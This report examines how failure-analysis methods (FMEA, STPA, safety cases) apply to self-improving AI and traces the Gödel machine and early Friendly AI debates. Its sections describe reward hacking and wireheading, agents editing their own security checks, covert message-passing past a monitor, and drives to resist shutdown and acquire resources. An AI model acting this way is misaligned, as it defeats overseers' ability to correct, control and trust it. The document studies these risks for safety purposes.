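# Failure-mode analysis in plans for building self-improving AI systems

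## Self-improving AI projects and the analysis of failure

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a better one, which then helps make the next. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, arguing that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors. The idea remained theoretical for decades, but parts of it are now ordinary engineering. Language models write code for the companies that train them, produce some of their own training data, and revise the programs that run them.

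Failure-mode analysis comes from an older engineering tradition. Engineers in aviation, car-making and nuclear power list the ways each part of a design could fail (its failure modes), preferably before they build anything, and work out what would prevent or reveal each one. Plans for self-improving AI have often described the mechanism of improvement at length but included much less of this analysis.

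*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the term RSI to whole research arrangements of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not just to a single program that edits its own code. To qualify, the gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for further gains. The paper reserves "autonomous" RSI for cases in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing improvements with limited human direction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others mean a fully autonomous process. A company's claim to be close to RSI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

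### What a system can improve

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold is the program around the model, including prompts, tools, memory, and rules for retrying and stopping. A self-improving project can work on the scaffold, the weights, or the research process through which people and machines design and train the next model.

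Scaffold changes take the fewest resources because they need no retraining, and a person can read them line by line. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that updates both scaffold and weights, reports that most edits in earlier scaffold-only work improved software hygiene, such as parsing and retries. These edits rarely produced reasoning that the underlying model could not have produced from some prompt. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, still places full rewriting of an agent's source code closest to RSI, because the agent can then edit its own operating logic.

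*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a reason not to treat an agent with frozen weights as a fixed object. It represents the system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the changeable code, and assumes a ceiling V*(W), the best quality that any scaffold built by a model with those weights could reach. Below the ceiling, each rewrite of C can enlarge the set of programs the agent can build next, even though W stays the same.

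Weight changes are more fundamental and harder to inspect, since a learned change may be spread across the whole network. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define this kind of self-improvement as autonomous, meaning that it runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and continuous, meaning that each round builds on the results of earlier ones. In their scheme, the model gathers or generates data, selects the useful part, trains on it and refines its answers, with automatic evaluation throughout.

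The research process includes everything else that goes into a new model: the choice of problem, the experiments, the training code, and the decision about what counts as progress. Here a system improves its successor rather than itself. The current programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly target this process.

### The improvement loop

Whatever the target, the work repeats a cycle called the improvement loop, and each pass through it is a generation. An evaluator, which can consist of tests, scoring code or judges, determines whether a new version counts as better. For example, a coding agent might rewrite its own scaffold, with a set of programming tasks as the evaluator.

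1. Propose: the agent reads the logs of tasks it failed and suggests a change, say a new rule for retrying.
2. Modify: it applies the change to a copy of its own code.
3. Evaluate: the copy attempts the programming tasks, and the evaluator scores the results.
4. Select: if the copy beats its parent, the loop keeps it.
5. Retain: the loop stores the winner, together with any notes, skills or data it has produced, as the starting point for the next generation.
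6. Deploy: the new version goes to work with real permissions, and part of its work may be to propose the next change.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write the same cycle in symbols. The system at generation t is a state Sₜ, made up of its hardware and basic execution layer, its stored tools and memories, and its weights. An updater Uₜ uses experience Xₜ to generate a set of candidate changes. An evaluator Jₜ guides the choice of one of them, Δₜ*, and the next state is

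Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ*).

Whether Sₜ₊₁ is better or safer than Sₜ depends on the candidates and on J, since the formula guarantees neither. In some systems, U and J also change from one generation to the next.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by who checks the result. In the first group, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal does the scoring while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the second group. The survey also points out that "better" in self-improvement always means better according to some evaluator, and it traces the field's characteristic failures to this dependence on an evaluator.

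### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA, or failure mode and effects analysis, is a method that lists each part's possible failures and rates their severity, frequency and detectability. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces it to a United States military procedure of 1949 and notes that Ford brought it into car-making in the 1970s. A team with mixed expertise draws the process as a flowchart, writes down how each step could fail, with causes and effects, and gives every failure three ratings from 1 to 10. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

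RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

*Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a version of the detection scale in which 1 means that detection is almost certain and 10 that it is almost impossible. This is the reverse of what most people expect, but it makes a high number bad on every scale.

If the coding agent can read the test harness (the program that runs its tests), a new version might pass by learning the harness without getting better at programming.

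| Evaluator | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's reach | New version passes because it has learned the test harness | A worse version becomes the parent of the next generation | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 |
| Out of the agent's reach | Same | Same | 7 | 5 | 3 | 105 |

These ratings are illustrative, not measured. In the second row, the engineers have moved the evaluator to a machine the agent cannot read from or write to. A version that has learned the old tests now does visibly worse on tests it has never seen, so the detection rating falls from 8 to 3 and the product falls to 105. A real team might well lower the occurrence rating too, but it stays at 5 here to isolate the effect on detection.

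Published analyses of machine learning have the same structure. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) rates one failure in an AI-supported clinical imaging process 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection. The product of these ratings is 240, which puts a rare error that nobody would see high on the list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the worksheet to data, tools, human procedures and governance, and pairs each failure with a signal that would reveal it and a control that would limit it.

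Multiplying the ratings has a well-known flaw. The ratings are ranks, which give an order but not distances, so a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) set out the consequences in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the product in a row of 3 × 8 × 8 but only 24 in a row of 8 × 3 × 8, although both rows start at 192. In the example above, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 7 and detection 4 would also score 280, though few engineers would treat a frequent catastrophe as equivalent to a moderately serious cheat. The drop to 105 also doesn't mean that the risk has fallen by five-eighths.

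Shebl and colleagues also checked what real teams leave out. Two hospital groups used FMEA on the prescribing and giving of two antibiotics, and the researchers compared their lists with 22 incidents on file. Nine of the incidents were of kinds that neither list included, and seven of those were missed doses. The sample is small and comes from one hospital trust, but if experienced clinicians can overlook a missed dose, the failures missing from an FMEA for a self-improving agent deserve at least as much worry as the scores of those it lists.

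### System-theoretic process analysis

A table of parts can also miss accidents that happen when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Unfolding the spacecraft's legs produced false signals in the touchdown sensors. The software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors were as sensitive as intended, and the software followed its requirements, which did not mention the false signals.

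STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between controllers and what they control. The analyst works through these stages:

- Losses are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, such as deaths, damage to other people's property or a leak of secret data.
- Hazards are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the coding agent, one hazard would be that an unchecked version runs with access to outside computers.
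- The control structure is a diagram of who commands what, and of the feedback that comes back. Engineers control a release gate, and the gate controls which version runs.
- Unsafe control actions are commands that create a hazard in a particular context. A controller may fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Here: the gate releases a version that could edit its own test results.
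- Loss scenarios explain how the unsafe command could come about. Perhaps the gate's only feedback is a log file that the agent itself writes.

Leveson and Thomas combine the first two stages, so their handbook has four steps. The last stage depends on the process model, which is whatever the controller takes to be true about the thing it controls. In Thomas's (2024) diagram of the Mars accident, the controller followed a correct rule, but its process model wrongly showed the craft on the ground. A release gate that relies on a forged test log likewise applies a correct rule to false information.

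The handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that FMEA and similar methods found, plus others. This claim comes from STPA's own developers. STPA is deliberately a worst-case analysis and does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so a project with limited time needs another way to decide what to fix first.

### Safety cases

FMEA and STPA produce lists of what could go wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them.

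Their sketch of a case for a large language model shows what each part contains. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities to cause such harm, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to break it. The scope includes a margin for a year of expected improvement from better scaffolds and prompts, plus a stated amount of further training. Once the system passes that margin, the developer must write a new case.

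Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but dropped much of the practice. In defence and aerospace, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe to fly rests on choices its engineers made throughout development as well as on the absence of crashes in testing. The paper argues that safety cases for AI mostly justify a finished model at deployment. This is fair criticism of much of the work it reviews, though the expiry margin in Buhl and colleagues' sketch partly addresses it. The objection matters more for RSI, because there may never be a finished model.

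### The favourable-outcome assumption

A favourable-outcome assumption is a step in a plan that relies on a good result without any analysis of how it could fail or how failure would be noticed. Even if the assumption turns out to be true, it is a defect because the plan includes no way to find out if it is false, which reverses the burden of proof in a safety case. In plans for self-improving AI, it usually takes one of four forms.

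The assumption that a higher score means a better system can fail through reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It can also fail without any cheating. Gong and colleagues describe an evaluator that rewards completed tasks but doesn't check for broken permissions, so over successive generations it will favour versions that break them. How risky the assumption is depends on the task. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's assessment of its own work, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the checking is strongest. A team whose agent proves theorems can therefore rely on its score much more than a team whose agent writes research proposals.

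Gong and colleagues cite studies in which further training weakened a model's earlier safety behaviour, sometimes even when the training data looked harmless. They conclude that capability and safety need separate tests. The studies undermine the assumption that a better system keeps its goals, but Gong and colleagues note that they do not by themselves establish drift over many rounds of self-improvement.

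A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* finds that sandboxes or similar controlled environments are used across the fields it surveys, partly to limit the consequences of failure. But a sandbox's protection depends on its configuration, and a configuration that contained one generation of a system may not contain a more capable one. Gong and colleagues note that when AI tools also redesign the hardware or the execution environment, a repair can pass every functional test and still weaken an access control.

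The assumption that people will notice a failure in time holds only if there is a visible sign, someone is looking at it, and that person has the authority and time to act. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated feedback on their tasks was enough for agents with fixed weights to develop covert ways of passing confidential information to one another while a monitor read their messages. In a September 2026 statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI said it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with self-improvement.

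### Why self-improvement strains these methods

Each of the three methods starts from a description of the system: a list of parts for FMEA, a control diagram for STPA, and a scope for a safety case. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis worked best for largely deterministic systems that do not learn, adapt or gain new capabilities. A self-improving system does all three, and it may change its own control structure while running, which would make the STPA diagram inaccurate.

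Engineers therefore test a different version from the one that runs later. A detection rating of 3 applies to one generation and one set of tests, and those tests may miss what the next generation proposes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a suitable constraint from STPA: safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times, and if they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Meeting this constraint requires a trustworthy measurement of capability at every generation, so it still depends on the evaluator.

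And the evaluator may be open to modification. Gong and colleagues contrast an agent that stores one unsafe repair as a reusable skill with an agent that edits the procedure for admitting skills, so that it skips the security check. The stored repair affects the tasks that call on it; the edited procedure can affect every later update. As a partial remedy they measure each change against a reference evaluator J* and environment E* that stay fixed:

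Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J*, E*) − r(Sₜ; J*, E*),

where r is the measured risk of one kind of harm and a positive result means that the risk has risen. This works only while J* stays out of the system's reach, and a fixed test also ages. An agent that once bypassed a permission check may learn to alter the test harness instead, and the old permission tests would not register the new behaviour. Engineers need a fixed test in order to compare generations and new tests in order to find new failures, and neither can do the other's job.

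Faults can also pass from one generation to the next. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission. One uses it once and saves nothing. The other saves it as a skill, earns a high score and uses it again, and a model that later trains on those records may learn the shortcut too. Deleting the original skill would not remove the shortcut from that model. Small error rates also add up. If an evaluator lets a harmful change through in one generation out of a hundred, and the generations are independent, the chance that at least one has entered after fifty generations is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The assumption of independence is probably optimistic, because an early fault that weakens the evaluator makes later ones more likely.

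Engineers have not yet fully adapted failure-analysis methods to self-improving AI. Barrett and colleagues built a framework to help operators find the causes of lost control, but they list AI systems that recursively self-improve or modify their own training among the cases it does not yet fully address.

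## The Gödel machine and the early plans for general AI

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, first circulated the design in September 2003, and it appeared as a book chapter in 2007. Most plans for self-improvement assume at some point that the new version will be better than the old one, whereas Schmidhuber's design requires a proof. That proof also rests on premises, and much of the early argument about self-improving AI was about premises of this kind.

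Schmidhuber (2017) dates his work on self-improving AI from his 1987 diploma thesis, when the subject already had a poor record. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recalls that it was on the programme of the 1956 Dartmouth conference. Attempts to build a system that could keep improving itself then failed for half a century, and sceptics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Builders knew from experience that a program could stop getting better, but they had not seen one get better at the wrong thing.

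### How the machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts from an ordinary computer that runs for a lifetime of T time steps. Its state, s, is the contents of its memory at a given moment, and its environment, Env, is the world outside it. The initial program, p(1), has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other, a proof searcher, looks for better programs.

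The designer also supplies a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every situation the machine could be in. The standard choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ],

where the sum runs from the present step to T, r(τ) is the reward input at step τ, and E_μ is the expected value under μ, the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds.

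To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Schmidhuber sorts them into six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how the memory changes from one step to the next.
- Reward axioms give the value of each kind of input and the cost of each operation.
- Environment axioms state whatever the designer knows about the outside world. They can be vague, and may say only that μ belongs to some set M of possible distributions.
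- A fourth group contains the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols.
- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at the start, including p(1) itself. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Utility axioms state the overall goal, u.

The search then goes like this:

1. The searcher runs a short program called a proof technique, which builds up a proof line by line and can read any part of the memory. The only lines it can add are axioms, valid inferences from earlier lines, and observed memory values, so an invalid step cannot get in.
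2. The proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, called switchprog.
3. An instruction called check compares the last line of the proof with a fixed template, the target theorem.
4. If the line matches and enough time remains, the machine hands control to switchprog, which can overwrite the whole of p, including the searcher.
5. If the line does not match, the search continues.

The target theorem is an inequality about a single bit of memory, the switchbit, at a time t₁ shortly after the check:

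u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The left side is the expected reward if the machine hands over to switchprog, and the right side is the expected reward if it carries on with p. The machine only has to prove which is larger, which can be much easier than calculating either number. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, where the time saved over the machine's lifetime clearly exceeds the time it takes to make the change.

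Blind search through all possible proofs would take far too long, so the searcher divides its time among proof techniques. Each technique w is a program with a starting probability P(w), and shorter programs are more probable. In phase i, the searcher runs each technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱP(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Schmidhuber proves that this method needs at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable technique would need, but the constant is 1/P(w), which can be enormous. For a technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from 50, it is 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. He accepts this because the machine may later prove that a faster searcher is worth installing, although the slow searcher has to find that proof first.

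### The global optimality theorem

The design's main result, the global optimality theorem, is that switching to a rewrite that passes the check has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The theorem assumes that the designer can state the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them.

The proof shows that the machine will not take the first small gain it finds if doing so would make it miss a larger one, because the right side of the inequality covers everything the old program would go on to do, including any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose that rewrite A is worth 10 units and would rule out rewrite B, which is worth 15. If the axioms imply that the searcher would find B after a delay that loses 2 units, waiting is worth 13. The inequality for A is then false, and a machine with consistent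 and true axioms will not prove it.

Schmidhuber holds that one proof covers the whole chain of rewrites, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for all the further rewrites it makes possible. When people asked what would stop a later self-change from being destructive, he answered that the design had fully taken care of it.

"Globally optimal" here means optimal relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher that the designer started with. The theorem doesn't show that the machine will find any rewrite, or that the result will be good for anyone.

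### Failures that the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not require the utility function to express what the designer wants. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain two-bit input reads 11. Suppose a warehouse robot gets this input when a sensor registers a parcel on the right shelf, about once every thousand steps. Suppose also that the robot can prove that a piece of card over the sensor would give the same reading at every step, and that fixing the card in place takes 10,000 steps. With a million steps left, covering the sensor would yield 2.97 million units of reward, while shelving parcels would yield about 3,000. A rewrite that makes the robot cover the sensor therefore passes the proof check and is the right one by the theorem's standard, even though it is reward hacking.

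Schmidhuber writes that in certain "uninteresting" environments, a machine gets the most reward by becoming dumb. It repeats one pleasure-giving action forever and may delete most of its other software, including the proof searcher. He doesn't discuss what would happen if a designer created such an environment by mistake.

Schmidhuber does address a related worry, that the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that assigns huge rewards. It cannot do this, because it must judge any replacement by its current function. But by the same rule, a machine built with the wrong goal would have no reason to install the right one, unless the wrong goal already gave some weight to accepting corrections from its designers.

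A utility function can also be wrong because of what it omits. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a hundred-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware from physical resources in its environment, if it could prove that this would increase its expected reward. He also notes that the expected reward takes into account the possibility of extending its life "through appropriate actions". Neither calculation accounts for the people who own those resources or who may need to switch the machine off, unless a designer includes them in the utility function.

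False axioms are a different kind of failure, because the theorem requires only that the axioms be consistent, and consistent axioms can still be false. If the true distribution μ lies outside the set M that the designer allowed for, every proof will be valid but the conclusions may still be wrong. In STPA's terms, the axioms are the machine's process model, and a false model could mislead the machine as badly as the Mars Polar Lander's model misled the lander. An FMEA team would have to give this failure a detection rating near 10, because no step in the design compares the axioms with actual outcomes.

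Hardware faults could do worse damage, because the machine can turn an observed memory value into a theorem. If the hardware axioms imply that a cell contains 0 and a faulty chip leaves a 1 there, the machine can derive both statements. In classical logic a contradiction implies every other statement, so the target theorem becomes provable for any rewrite, including a disastrous one. Schmidhuber does not work through this case, but he says that all physical hardware is prone to error, so a realistic Gödel machine should use axioms that hold only with some probability, and that predictions of that kind do not contradict an unexpected observation. This avoids the contradiction, but someone still has to get the probabilities right.

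The limit Schmidhuber discusses most is that some useful rewrites have no proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time will also miss proofs that are too long. This is the least dangerous of the failures, since the machine just stays as it is, but it is probably also why the design has remained theoretical. Schmidhuber says that if there is no proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". That seems too strong, because engineers adopt changes every day based on tests, without any proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, named after Schmidhuber's design, also uses test scores instead of proofs.

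The design also has no way to undo a rewrite. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, periodically checked whether reward had come in faster since each self-modification and reversed the modifications that had not helped. Schmidhuber calls the Gödel machine theoretically much more powerful, which is true if its axioms are true, but if they are false, the older method might still detect a rewrite that had not helped. His paper describes no person who approves rewrites, no record that the machine cannot alter, and no limit on what a rewrite may change, except for a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves.

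### Whether a system can trust its successor

Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers all later generations runs into a problem in logic. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes the problem. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor. One agent "trusts" another, in the sense explained in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, if it can formally prove that the other's conclusions will be true.

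Let T be the axioms and rules that a parent system reasons with, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor uses T too, and it acts whenever it finds a proof in T that an action is safe. The parent cannot check those actions one by one, because a more capable successor will think of things that the parent has not. It therefore needs a general principle, that whatever T proves about safety is true:

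□φ → φ, for every safety claim φ.

Löb's theorem (1955) states that if T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. A system that could prove □φ → φ for every φ would therefore prove every safety claim, including the false ones. So a parent with reliable axioms cannot prove this general principle, which it needs to approve a successor with the same axioms.

The parent can approve a successor that reasons with a weaker system, since T may well be able to prove that a weaker T′ makes no mistakes. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so over a long series of improvements each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but said that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They also left the case of agents that reason with probabilities largely open.

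How far this limits a Gödel machine depends on the rewrite. If a rewrite only makes the searcher faster, the old and new versions produce the same proofs, and the machine may be able to compare them without deciding whether those proofs are true. Justifying a searcher that will find new proofs and act on them seems harder, because the argument seems to need something like the principle that Löb's theorem forbids. Schmidhuber's guarantee still holds for any rewrite that passes the check, but the most important rewrites may never pass.

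Later work has moved away from strict proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he had no positive result to put in its place. The paper sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. More than twenty years after the Gödel machine, researchers are still working out the conditions under which a system can rely on its successor.

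### The criticism of 2001 to 2008

Yudkowsky was writing about failure in self-improving AI before the Gödel machine existed. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described design features meant to make an AI benevolent and analysed how AI minds would probably differ from human ones. He named particular failures, as an FMEA team would. One was wireheading, in which a system stimulates its own reward signal directly, as the parcel robot does with its piece of card.

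According to Alex_Altair's short summary of the document, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, making an AI friendly depends on architecture, content and depth of understanding, and raw computing power does little to help. With powerful enough computers, programmers who understand less can still build some kind of AI by brute force. Faster computers therefore help people build AI more than they help them build friendly AI. If this is right, a project's progress in capability is no evidence that its safety work is keeping up.

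The critics made optimistic assumptions of their own. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had proposed a design for safe superintelligent machines, objected that Yudkowsky had neglected politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that any regulations passed by Congress would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky also thought regulation was unnecessary because an existing force already tended to ensure friendliness in the most advanced projects. Hibbard called this a fundamental error. His argument was the stronger one on this point, because Yudkowsky relied on whichever project came first being run sensibly and offered no way to check that it was.

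*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006 draft, published in a book in 2008) opens with the claim that AI's greatest danger is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky's best-known example is the flawed argument that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument fails because it moves from what the system could do to what it will do without establishing that the system would have any motive to do it.

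People also infer motive from capability in more serious examples. A more capable system could find the flaws in its own code or help its designers check its successor, but anyone who lists these abilities as safeguards is assuming that the system would be motivated to use them that way. Pessimists can make the same mistake just as easily, by going from "an AI could overpower us" to "it will" without considering motive. A failure analysis therefore always needs to pair a claim about capability with a claim about what the system's training or utility function would lead it to do, and give a reason to believe the second claim.

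The essay also distinguishes technical failure, where the designers choose a good goal but the system does not work as they expected, from philosophical failure, where the goal itself is bad. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's design as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had proposed machines that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and whose reward would depend on it. Yudkowsky asked what would prevent such a machine from filling space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser better than any human, and tiny pictures would not fool it. His reply deals with the tiny pictures but not with the general difficulty, because a machine with a perfect recogniser would still be rewarded for happy expressions, and a powerful one might find ways to produce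 them without improving anyone's life.

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro drew on economics to ask whether a system would still behave as its designers intended after many generations of self-improvement. He argued that such systems converge on one architecture, the rational agent of John von Neumann's microeconomics, which has a fixed utility function and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. His reasoning was roughly that a system that examines its own decisions will find choices that waste resources by its own standards and will correct them.

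In his paper on "basic AI drives", Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would need very careful design to be safe. Otherwise it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program in these behaviours, because each helps with almost any goal, including playing chess.

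The Gödel machine is close to the agent that Omohundro describes, because it maximises expected utility from its first step. Schmidhuber, as a builder, presents two of Omohundro's drives as advantages in his example of a hundred-year machine that spends a decade building hardware and his remark about extending a lifespan. Omohundro's argument is less secure for other systems. It shows what a system tends towards if it can inspect and repair its own choices, but not how strong the tendency is, or whether it appears within ten generations or ten thousand. Omohundro wrote that the worst traits of such systems resemble those of human psychopaths, but that people can influence the outcome through the design of the first systems and the social setting in which they operate.

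Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source general-AI project OpenCog, doubted that anyone could get much further by theory alone. He pointed out that a mathematical proof that an AI would stay friendly might need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. Someone would also have to define friendliness formally, and moral philosophers have not managed to do that for human morality. He preferred to build early systems and learn from how they behaved. His objections to proof are sound, and they apply equally to the Gödel machine's utility function. But they support building first only if the early systems are weak enough, and watched closely enough, for their failures to be survivable. A plan has to establish separately that these conditions hold.

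### Growing a system and testing it

Schmidhuber himself co-wrote one of the most direct replies to the Gödel machine, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), with Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at IDSIA, and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University. They observed that earlier researchers took an agent and a proposed self-modification as given, and asked whether the agent could prove that the change was beneficial and safe. This approach did not address where good proposals come from or how to build a system capable of judging them.

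In a research proposal reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), Steunebrink warns that highly intelligent machines may break important constraints by modifying themselves, and lists three problems with using proofs to prevent this. First, proofs depend on idealised assumptions that describe the world and the intended constraints inaccurately. Second, systems that rely on proof are limited by Löb's theorem. Third, finding a rewrite that is both significant and provably good takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $196,650 for the project.

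The alternative, which he and his co-authors called experience-based AI, starts with a small system and lets it grow. The system's changes to itself are very small, additive and reversible, and it does not have to prove anything about a change before making it. Each change is tentative at first. The system gradually gives it more influence if experience supports it and drops it if experience contradicts it. Meanwhile, people teach the system step by step and test how well it has understood the material. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* calls for a "test theory" to put this testing on a firm basis.

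This restores the rollback that the success-story algorithm had and the Gödel machine lacked. In safety-case terms, evidence now accumulates for as long as the system runs, so there are many chances to detect a false assumption. The Future of Life Institute reports that Steunebrink worried that relying on proofs in controlled settings places too much faith in the proof and too much responsibility on the designers. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of slides for a safety workshop, Steunebrink (2017) wanted to separate the responsibility of those who build the initial system from that of those who teach it. The distinction helps in deciding who should have noticed a failure. It could also let failures go unnoticed if the builders assume that the teachers are checking and the teachers assume that the builders have made the system safe to teach.

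Continual testing has its own weaknesses. Small reversible changes are safe only while their effects can also be reversed, and the effects of an action in the outside world may be permanent. A long series of additions that each look harmless can also combine into something that no single test covered. Most importantly, the proposal relies on tests instead of a proof, and in 2016 the theory of how to test such a system had yet to be developed. The paper is right that this theory is needed, but does not provide it.

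*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) takes a position between proof and testing. It describes a system that keeps its underlying model frozen and can change only a small add-on and the surrounding code. A gate admits each change only with a statistical certificate, and the certificates draw on a fixed error budget. "Anytime-valid" means that the statistical guarantee holds no matter when someone checks the results. Unlike the Gödel machine, which required certainty, the gate allows for some error and needs no complete set of axioms about the world. Improvement is limited, however, because the gate can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

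### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

These arguments concerned a handful of designs. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) looked at what builders in general were doing about safety. He tried to identify every active project that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Not all of these projects planned on self-improvement, so the survey's scope is wider than this report's. Baum searched eleven earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, and most of them were not active on safety.

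*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the survey with more sources, including Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found 72 active projects with a presence in 37 countries, counting a project as active if it had published a visible update within three years. The added search methods turned up 26 of the 39 projects that were new to the survey, so most of the apparent growth came from a more thorough search. The survey left out the many groups working on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless a group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI.

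For each project, the researchers read whatever was public and assigned one of four safety codes. "Active" meant that the project had dedicated efforts on AGI safety, and "moderate" meant that it acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts. "Dismissive" meant that it argued the concerns were mistaken. If the researchers could not tell, they coded the project "unspecified". They also recoded Baum's original 2017 projects by the new rules and added the ones he had missed.

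| Set of projects | Total | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as first identified | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2017, with later finds added | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

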